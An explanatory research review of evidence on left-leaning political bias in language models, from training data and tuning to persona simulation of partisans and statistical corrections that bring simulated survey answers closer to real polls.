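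### Left-leaning text

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers study open models whose developers publish theirs. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the training text of three such models, excluding code and mathematics. They used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

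| Text | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Later training (OLMo 3) | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Later training (OLMo 3) | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

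Political documents are a small minority in all six collections, but left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in each. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed 41% of left-leaning news articles and 25% of right-leaning ones in a test.

To test whether models echo this text, Ceron and colleagues gave them 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They compared the models' positions in eight policy areas with those in the text and found an average correlation of 0.88. For example, both leaned towards a larger welfare state and against free-market economic policy.

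This evidence is weaker than it looks because the four pretraining collections are very similar politically (they correlate at 0.96 on average). A model's answers would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call the link an association. To show that the training text causes the answers, someone would have to change the text and retrain a model.

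Differences between languages are also consistent with the leaning coming from training text. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models lean furthest left in English and can be centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish and Romanian. The paper suggests that English-language news, academic writing and social media skew liberal, and that larger models lean further left because they reproduce this skew better. But *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that model size made little difference.

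### What tuning changes

A *base model* is a model straight after pretraining. Comparing it with the tuned version people chat with should show what the later training adds. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three such pairs on questions from the Cooperative Election Study. On their voter scale, strong Democrats average about −3.

On the 2022 questions, two of the three base models were close to voters who identify with neither party. The third, Llama 3.1 70B, was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three were at about −2.75. The table shows how far each model moved to the left.

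| Model | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Tuning also made the answers more one-sided. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions took one side about as consistently as strong partisans do.

But a base model can look centrist just because it answers badly. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth pair of models because the base version of Mistral Nemo always chose the first option. The other three mostly gave the same answers when the options were swapped. A model that supported nearly every proposal would also pass that check, and it would land near the centre if the survey mixed liberal and conservative proposals. *Only a Little to the Left* also found base models near zero and tuned ones further left, but the base models answered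 so poorly that their positions were very uncertain.

Ceron and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3 suggest that tuning strengthens an existing tilt. The base version leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions, but more weakly. The example answers in the tuning data expressed stronger positions than the pretraining text in five of the eight policy areas. On free-market economic policy, the pretraining text expressed the stronger position, so tuning may not strengthen a model's leaning on every economic question.

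Tuning has a different effect on written answers. *The Neutral Mask* compared how the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B continued 84 openings. The base version wrote in whatever voice the opening suggested. It wrote that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people", and that Trump's presidency was "a disaster for the environment". The tuned version described the subject neutrally or listed arguments on both sides.

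But its larger relative, Llama 3.1 70B, moved left after tuning when it had to answer in one word. Tuning therefore seems to make a model more likely to present several views, and to pick the liberal one if it can give only one. Röttger and colleagues found that some of the lean remains even in written answers.

The people who rate answers during tuning are an obvious possible source of the leaning. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, argue that these raters represent a particular slice of the world's population and pass on its values. But none of these comparisons of models before and after tuning isolates the effect of the ratings, because tuning also includes example answers. In OLMo 3's tuning data, the example answers were more one-sided than the pairs of better and worse answers.

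Safety tuning, which makes models refuse harmful requests, might also stop them from voicing some people's opinions. If so, personas should become more accurate without it. In July 2026, Ku and colleagues used their Taiwanese survey to compare three models with and without safety tuning. Without it, one model was clearly less accurate, another was slightly less accurate and the third was about the same. The effect on how much the answers varied also differed between models. The test measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the models' leaning changed.

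### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that training a chatbot to be harmless and honest must make it lean left. Harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of liberal morality. Conservative morality gives more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. Honesty means following the best evidence, and some false beliefs, such as denial of climate change, are more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the leaning as a defect are in effect arguing against making AI safe.

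The part about honesty has some experimental support. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues found that pushing models to be more truthful about facts also moved them to the political left, a result Hagendorff cites.

The argument works much better for climate science than for unions. An honest chatbot has to get the effects of unions right, but honesty doesn't settle whether it should approve of them. Harmlessness doesn't settle it either, because supporters can point to low wages without unions and critics can point to jobs lost because of them. The two goals also don't imply an answer on whether companies should take public stances. If models lean left on such questions, something besides these goals must contribute.

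On tariffs, honesty could push a model towards economists' criticism of them, which, as the previous section explained, isn't distinctively left-wing.

In Lee and colleagues' economic test, most models' factual errors tilted slightly towards government intervention, which shouldn't happen if their leaning came purely from honesty.

Balanced answers also make it harder to call the leaning inevitable. The tuned Llama in *The Neutral Mask* gave both sides of political questions, and most of the models in Barmettler's Swiss referendum test voted like centrists. Hagendorff replies that a model can achieve neutrality by giving false claims equal weight. That is a fair warning about vaccines, but a model can describe the case for and against a union without saying anything false.

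Hagendorff also concedes that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness. This weakens the conclusion, because the leaning would then depend on which values a developer selects. The argument then supports only a narrower claim, that a developer who defines harm mainly as prejudice and exclusion will probably get a model that leans left on social issues.

### Company rules on neutrality

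Developers also write rules for political questions, and these rules have affected whether chatbots answer more than which side they take. In early 2023, OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to give opinions on controversial political subjects. The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* tested this with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of the statements and GPT-3.5 on 33. When the prompt required a multiple-choice answer, both models answered directly about 80% of the time.

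In 2025 Meta described the leaning as a fault. It said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that it wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Löhr and colleagues' results allow a rough check on Llama 4, that year's generation. On the Political Compass, scored here from −1 (furthest left) to +1 (furthest right), one Llama 4 model had the same economic score as the older Llama 3.3 (−0.92), but its social score was closer to the centre (−0.61, compared with −0.81). The quiz permits only "agree" or "disagree", so it couldn't have detected any improvement in explaining both sides.

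xAI has presented Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Aldahoul and colleagues found that its models were the most conservative on average, yet they were still on the Democratic side of the voter scale. The company's aims may have moved Grok somewhat, but its models could also differ because of their training text.

### Does a persona replace the leaning?

If a model adds a persona to its default liberal leaning instead of replacing that leaning, the Republicans and Democrats it simulates should both be more liberal than real ones.

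In the best-known study of the question, *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) had ChatGPT answer the Political Compass with no persona, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They repeated this 100 times with the statements in random order and averaged the results. Across the 62 statements, the default answers correlated at 0.96 with the Democrat's and at −0.12 with the Republican's.

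The correlation of −0.12 between the default answers and a Republican's means that one set was almost no guide to the other, whereas the correlation of −0.86 with a "radical Republican" means those answers were close to opposite. On 62 politically neutral questions, the default answers closely matched both parties' answers, so the party labels alone didn't create the difference.

AI Snake Oil severely criticizes the method used by Motoki and colleagues, who tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT didn't use, with a prompt that ruled out refusals. The model supplied the Democrat's and Republican's answers, so the study can't show that the default answers resembled those of real Democrats. The model also wrote the "politically neutral" questions.

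The layout of the prompt may be an even bigger problem. For each statement, the model had to write its own choice, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's, all on one line. It could easily have repeated its own answer as the Democrat's. AI Snake Oil reports that when Colin Fraser swapped the order of the two parties, the model's own answers mostly agreed with the Republican's. The prompt also asked the model to predict what an average Democrat would choose, rather than to answer as one.

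In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) avoided order effects by putting each statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo in a separate conversation. The model rated its agreement with six liberal and six conservative statements from −3 to +3.

| | Liberal statements | Conservative statements |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.15 | −1.52 |
| Democratic persona | 1.94 | −2.29 |
| Republican persona | 0.36 | 0.19 |

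With a Democratic persona, the model agreed with liberal statements about as much as it did by default. A Republican persona moved its answers a long way, but only to the middle. The Republican persona seems to have only partly overcome the model's default leaning. *Only a Little to the Left* also found that prompts couldn't steer tuned models to the other side of the political spectrum.

The Republican persona's averages were middling, but most of its answers were extreme. The standard deviations were 2.8 and 2.9, close to the maximum for this scale, which implies that at least four in five answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The persona prompt may also have contributed to the middling averages. It described a Republican as someone who wants fewer government services and a free market, but some statements were about subjects such as homosexuality, on which a free-market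 Republican could reasonably give liberal answers.

Löhr and colleagues tested a wider range of personas in October 2025. They asked eight models to agree or disagree with the Political Compass statements, first without a persona and then with one defined by sex, ethnicity, country or language. All eight leaned left by default, with economic scores between −0.57 and −0.92.

Personas barely changed the leaning of some models. Llama 3.3 scored the same when it played a man, a white person or an American as it did with no persona. The largest change was in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which moved from −0.81 to about −0.20 on economics when it played a white person, but stayed left of centre. Many of the smaller shifts mean little, because a change of 0.08 apparently represents a single changed answer.

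Changing the language of the questions often affected answers more than adding a persona did. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers hardly changed when it played a French speaker in English, but its economic score moved 0.24 to the right when the questions were in French. Löhr and colleagues call the effect of a persona an *explicit* stereotype and the effect of a language an *implicit* one. A survey that uses a chatbot to simulate Spanish-speaking Americans could therefore give different results in English and Spanish, even with identical personas.

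The study didn't test Democratic or Republican personas or compare its results with real people's answers. It shows that a weak hint about identity can leave the default leaning in place, but a party label is a much stronger hint. Chatbots playing partisans usually exaggerate the differences between the parties, so they don't keep their default answers as Llama 3.3 did.

### Answering as a Republican and answering to one

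A chatbot playing a Republican should approve of unions about as often as real Republicans do. When a Republican user asks whether unions are good for workers, there is no poll for the answer to match, so the natural comparison is with the answer a Democrat would get. Changing the answer to suit the user is personalisation. A model could be good at role-play and still personalise too much, or be bad at role-play without personalising too much.

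ChatGPT can get information about a user from *custom instructions*, a text box where users describe themselves, and from *memory*, which stores information from earlier conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used both features to create a Republican-sounding and a Democratic-sounding user, with statements about guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that never mentioned a party. They then asked GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects and compared its answers with those it gave a user who had expressed no views.

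Some answers followed party lines closely. When asking how to improve America, the Republican-sounding user with custom instructions got advice to secure the border and support local school choice, while the Democratic-sounding one got suggestions of clean energy and automatic voter registration. Every version of the user got a yes when asking whether voter registration should be necessary, though the emphasis differed.

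Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The table shows the average overlap with the answers given to the user who stated no views.

| | Custom instructions | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic-sounding user | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Republican-sounding user | 0.26 | 0.25 |

They take this as support for a left-leaning default, but the support is thin because most of the figures come from one answer per question and the measure ignores what the words mean. The overlap between the two Republican-sounding versions was 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between the Republican-sounding and Democratic-sounding users when both relied on memory. Differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance.

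ChatGPT stored support for diversity programmes in its memory after a single message. It hadn't stored opposition to them after 20 messages, many of which it answered with counterarguments, so Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had to tell it to remember. They used only one account for each side, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is common, though, ChatGPT's memory would contain more of its liberal users' opinions than of its conservative users'.

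Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers audited the answers ChatGPT gave to 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension put each question to a participant's own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory.

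The repeated questions matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The researchers measured how far answers with memory differed from those without it, then subtracted the usual difference between two answers under the same setting. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Any constant leaning in the judges should cancel out, since they rated both kinds of answer.

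These averages are tiny, but individual answers sometimes changed a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) about the Senate race without memory, but with memory the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican concerned about drug prices, memory moved the answer from −1.5 to 0. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasise.

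One of the audit's questions was "How have the tariffs affected the country?", but there is no separate preliminary result for it. In the preliminary results overall, memory changed the slant most on questions about news, so a Republican might read more about protected factories and a Democrat more about prices, even if every fact in both answers is correct.

The audit probably understates personalisation as a whole. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location, and either could hint at the user's party. Most studies of default answers test models through an API, which leaves out such details. They therefore measure answers to an unidentified user, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models usually infer that this user is a researcher.

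## Methods that bring simulated answers closer to survey results

A correction that works is evidence of what caused the error. If a model's simulated Democrats and Republicans give more similar answers when their personas include more than party, the model was probably stereotyping. If subtracting the same number of points from both parties' results is enough to correct the error, the model was leaning in one direction for both parties.

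No published test of these remedies appears to give separate results for unions, corporate statements or tariffs.

### Personas that sometimes disagree with their party

Bang and colleagues, whose ordinary personas exaggerated the party gap, also designed a remedy in November 2026. Their *latent-predisposition personas* build on Converse's argument that mainly people who follow politics have consistently liberal or conservative opinions. The method has four steps:

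1. The researcher takes a real respondent's age, sex, race, education, party and ideology, and adds traits at random. A quarter of the personas follow politics very closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do. Each persona also gets a rating of how much it cares about six values, such as tradition and security. On some subjects it is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share its politics. Those who follow politics closely have no such departures, the middle group has them on about half of subjects, and the least interested on about 80%.
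2. The model answers each question as the persona, and the researcher reads the probability of each permitted answer.
3. The researcher sharpens these probabilities, so that a 60–40 split becomes about 94–6. Without this step, a persona asked twice changes its answer more often than a real person does.
4. The researcher adjusts the totals to match a poll, using either national figures or separate figures for each party.

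One persona is a college-educated White man in his thirties, a liberal and a strong Democrat, who rarely follows politics and relies on experience and gut feeling. He cares a lot about fairness but not much about personal success. Compared with most people who share his politics, he is noticeably more conservative on taxes, somewhat more conservative on climate and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. A persona for the union question would need a similar line about unions, because differences from the political group on one subject don't carry over to others.

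The table compares these personas with ordinary ones and with telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Each figure is the simulated party gap divided by the real one, after adjustment to national totals.

| Persona | Qwen3.8, General Social Survey | Gemma 4, General Social Survey | Qwen3.8, federal spending | Gemma 4, federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and ideology | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.78 |
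| The same, told that people hold mixed views | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| The same, with the best of five such instructions | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.95 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The new personas overcorrect, making the party gap 17% to 35% too narrow. Random departures weaken the link between party and opinion regardless of its actual strength, so nothing in the method limits the correction to the right amount. The result confirms that the party label was producing much of the excess gap. It is not evidence for or against a political leaning, because the departures are as often liberal as conservative and the national adjustment corrects the overall level separately. Adjusting each party to its own poll figures guarantees the correct gap, but a user who has those figures hardly needs the simulation for that question.

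Of the five instructions, the best on the tuning data was a reminder that people's opinions are often inconsistent and only loosely tied to party. Another began "Avoid stereotypes". On Qwen, such instructions worked largely by making the answers more random. In the survey on five policy areas, personas with the basic instruction and party-by-party adjustment were only 44% as consistent as real people when asked twice, compared with 95% for the new personas. When the instructed personas' answers were sharpened to make them more consistent, they exaggerated party differences again. On the General Social Survey, their party gap rose to 1.30, slightly wider than the 1.24 for sharpened personas without the instruction.

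The new personas' main advantage is combining stable answers with realistic links between opinions. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead of political departures made those links less realistic, so longer prompts alone don't explain the improvement. But on GPT-6.1-Sol, with totals adjusted by party, the simple instruction reproduced the links better. GPT-6.1-Sol tended to apply each departure to every question on a subject. It also answered all the questions in one call, though that may not be the cause. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found that GPT-5.4 simulated Singaporean respondents at least as well in one call as in separate calls.

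All three surveys are older than the models, so it is unclear whether the method works on new questions.

### Life stories

Life-story personas add detail about a person instead of random departures from the party line. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* used base models to invent about 40,000 people by answering open-ended interview questions about their lives. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text such as code. The researchers then gave each invented person a demographic questionnaire and matched the life stories to real survey respondents with similar traits.

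The personas answered questions about what partisans believe about each other. The table shows the Republican results for one base model, Qwen 2.5 72B, which received each persona's traits either as short questions and answers or through a life story.

| Difference measured | Real people | Short traits | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two sides' ratings of a party | 1.61 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
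| Between the two sides' views of a party's willingness to subvert democracy | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Between partisans' actual ratings and what the other side thinks they are | 1.18 | 4.50 | 1.06 |

With short traits, the model greatly understated partisan hostility, but its figure for how much people misjudge the other side was almost four times too large. Life stories brought all three results closer to real people's, so they don't simply shrink party differences. The low figures in the first two rows suggest that a party label alone has little effect on some base models.

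A separate test gave GPT-4o, a tuned model, expert-style summaries of the stories. The difference in its ratings was fairly close to the real one (1.49, compared with 1.61), but its answers varied far too little. The difference was therefore 3.8 times the spread of its answers, compared with 2.3 times among real people.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that much of the failure of simulated respondents comes from instructing assistants to play a role instead of using base models. The GPT-4o result fits this, but the results with short traits show that a base model isn't enough by itself.

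The size of the party gap also depends on how a story conveys party. When Bang and colleagues used tuned models to write a story that fit each persona's profile, the gap was still 1.12 to 1.71 times the real one in the four tests above. When the models wrote the stories before the researchers matched them to respondents, the gap fell to between 0.13 and 0.53 times the real one. These stories probably contained too little about politics, which would make the gap too small whether or not the model stereotypes.

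Life stories reduce errors from thin personas, but they can leave the gap between parties too wide or too narrow. They haven't been tested on policy questions newer than the models. The human studies of partisans' beliefs date from 2020 to 2023, before the tested models were released.

### Rewording questions to avoid socially approved answers

Some of what looks like a liberal leaning could be a habit of giving socially approved answers. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether different wording reduces this habit. They gave three models 5,441 personas and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. For nine of the questions, they judged one answer, such as increasing government help with health insurance, more socially approved than the others. All three models leaned towards the approved answers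 more than real people did, by an average of 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no difference.

They tried four changes:

- *Third-person wording* asked how "this respondent" would answer and replaced some loaded words. The average distance from real people's answers on this scale fell by 0.065 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose by 0.043 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only the first change was clearly larger than the variation between questions.
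- *Reversing the question* made the average results worse for all three models. On one question about gender roles, the reversed version arguably asked about something different.
- *Telling the model to value logic and evidence* moved GPT-4.1-mini 0.042 further from real people.
- *Asking for sincere answers*, with a promise not to judge them, moved it 0.065 further away.

A follow-up changed only the grammatical person, and the improvement for the two smaller models was more reliable. A user could therefore ask whether "this respondent" approves of labour unions and leave the rest of Gallup's question unchanged.

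We can't tell from these results whether the models favored socially approved answers or left-wing ones, because the approved answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions. The questions on gender roles and drug addiction are cleaner tests, since left and right disagree little on them. On gender roles, third-person wording made Llama 3.1 8B give the approved answer even more often. Chapala and colleagues compared only national totals, so the effect on the party gap is unknown.

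Third-person wording had similar effects on simulated answers to the 2024 election survey, which is newer than Llama 3.1 8B's training data. This result is a limited test of how the wording works on newer opinions. The wording also helped with only some questions in a survey of three other Western populations.

### Training on survey answers

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on a particular kind of data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on 3,229 Pew Research Center questions and the answers of 22 groups, including Democrats and Republicans. The training penalised a model for giving too little probability to answers that many people in a group chose. This addresses models' tendency to give everyone in a group that group's most common answer.

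Suh and colleagues measured error by how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to match the real survey results. On a question with two answers, a distance of 0.10 is an error of 10 percentage points. On unseen Pew questions, training cut Llama 2 7B's error from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats and from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans. This removed nearly half of the error for each party and most of the extra error for Republicans. Sampling noise alone would give an error of about 0.02. The measure doesn't show the direction of the errors, so the improvement could have come from less stereotyping, a weaker leaning or more realistic variety within each party.

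Across the four models, training also reduced error by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. But Suh and colleagues left open whether their models could follow changes in opinion over time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a larger project, with models trained on about 2.9 million answers from over 400,000 participants in social science studies. The models' errors on experiments left out of training were 26% to 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

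A stricter test had less encouraging results. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a preregistered analysis to compare simulated answers with people's answers to 22 questions in a 2026 survey. Nine questions were completely new, and the others had appeared in some form in earlier years. A model without fine-tuning gave answers statistically indistinguishable from people's on two questions, while one fine-tuned model did so on one question and the other on none. People's answers to repeated questions were stable from year to year, so changing opinion doesn't explain the errors. The survey included subjects such as home heating, where party affiliation may matter little.

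Fine-tuning can also change role-play without changing a model's default answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), training on one side's answers to Pew questions made models worse at answering as the other side. Further training to recognise each side's positions raised their success rate at switching sides on political questions to 66%, but 90% of their default answers still matched the side they had originally been trained on. A model can therefore become better at answering as a Republican and still lean liberal without a persona.

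### Shifting every group by the same amount

If a model makes the same error for every group, a national poll is enough to correct it:

corrected figure for a group = real national figure + (model's figure for the group − model's national figure)

Gallup's national figure for union approval is 71%. Suppose a liberal-leaning model puts national approval at 78% and Republican approval at 59%. The corrected Republican figure is 71 + (59 − 78) = 52%, the same as in Gallup's poll. If the model instead stereotypes Republicans, giving 71% nationally but 44% for Republicans, the correction leaves the 44% unchanged.

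Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, call this correction an *anchor*. They also tested a looser version, in which the prompt includes the national result but leaves its use up to the model. The test covered 246 questions from Economist/YouGov polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. The models estimated percentages for groups directly instead of playing individual voters.

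The researchers expressed accuracy as the size of the random sample from a group that would give an equally accurate estimate. The best model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 27 people. Using the national result as the estimate for every group was equivalent to a sample of 15, and including the national result in the model's prompt was equivalent to 163. On a question that splits people 60–40, going from 27 to 163 would reduce a typical error from about 9 points to 4.

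So a large part of the error came from the overall level of opinion, which one national figure can correct. That looks more like a general leaning than stereotyping, though outdated information or a misread question would also shift every group's answers in the same direction. The result is an average over twenty groups, defined by demographics, past vote, ideology and party, so the gap between parties may have improved less than the average.

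For national estimates, the best model's answers were as useful as asking 30 people. Showing the model recent results from other pollsters raised that number only to 31, while showing it half of the survey being simulated raised it to 54.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found a similar pattern in questions on topics such as life events. The models got the order of demographic groups partly right but the levels wrong, and corrections based on some groups reduced errors in others. Doudkin describes this as exploratory. In a separate test on three groups without published figures, the models' answers were no more accurate than the national results. The personas had no party affiliation, so the study can't show whether a constant correction works for Democrats and Republicans.

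### Correcting with a small human sample

A researcher can also measure the error by interviewing some real people. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a correction of this kind:

corrected share = λ × (share among all personas) + (share among the people interviewed − λ × share among their personas)

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which uses its answers fully.

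In an invented example, a model plays 5,000 Republicans, and 40% approve of unions. A researcher interviews 100 other Republicans, and 54% approve. When the model plays those same 100 people, 41% approve. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 40 + (54 − 41) = 53%. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 40 + (54 − 0.2 × 41) = 53.8%, almost the same as the 54% from the interviews alone.

The correction works whatever caused the error, so the researcher has to compare the parties to learn the cause. Here, the model's simulated Republican support for unions must be raised by 13 points. If its Democratic figure must be lowered, the model is exaggerating the gap between the parties. If that figure must also be raised, the model is understating support for unions in both parties.

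Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers per question to correct simulated answers. Their questions included two from Pew, one on people's standard of living compared with their parents' and one on whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four ways of simulating answers missed the real averages by 35% to 86% without correction and by 3% to 5% with the best weights on the simulated answers. Those weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. Adding the simulated answers increased the effective number of interviews by 1% to 7% on average, depending on the method.

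Simple arithmetic explains why the gain is so small. With many personas and the best weight:

gain = r² ÷ (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's answers and those of their personas. If *r* is 0.2, the effective number of interviews rises by 4%, from 100 to 104. Doubling it would take a correlation of 0.71. Using λ = 1 with a weak model is worse than leaving the model out, because its errors on individuals add noise. In the study, this reduced the effective number of interviews by about a third or more.

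A single correction for everyone can also make the simulated answers less accurate for some groups. On a diet survey, it reduced the error in six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Questions that divide the parties should therefore have a separate correction for each party.

Because the interviews are new, this correction doesn't depend on the model having information about recent events. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) raises the objection that a researcher with enough interviews to measure the error reliably might be just as happy using the interviews alone.

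### What to check on unions, corporate statements and tariffs

The first step is to check whether a recent poll already answers the question. When the Economist/YouGov polls repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as a new sample of 286 respondents, and adding a model's unaided estimate improved it by at most 1%. Older polls can be much less useful. By the same formula, Gallup's 2025 figure for Republican approval of unions was only as informative in 2026 as a new sample of about 21 Republicans, because the reported figure had moved 11 points. Fresh interviews are most needed on corporate statements, since the latest figures by party are from May 2025 and opinion had been changing quickly.

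On tariffs, the user should check Republicans who support the MAGA movement separately from those who don't. Randomly making some simulated Republicans disagree with their party on trade could produce the right average with the wrong Republicans dissenting.

Agreement between several chatbots isn't a useful check on any of the three questions. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

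The user also has to check the party gap, which takes more interviews than checking a national total. If opinion on unions matches what Gallup found in August 2026, 100 interviews in each party give a margin of error of about 12 points on the gap. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 530 interviews per party. A simulation with a 4% gain would save about 20 of those interviews. One equivalent to 163 respondents would save far more, but only if it is as accurate on unions as it was on the average poll question. It may not be, because half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it did worst on.
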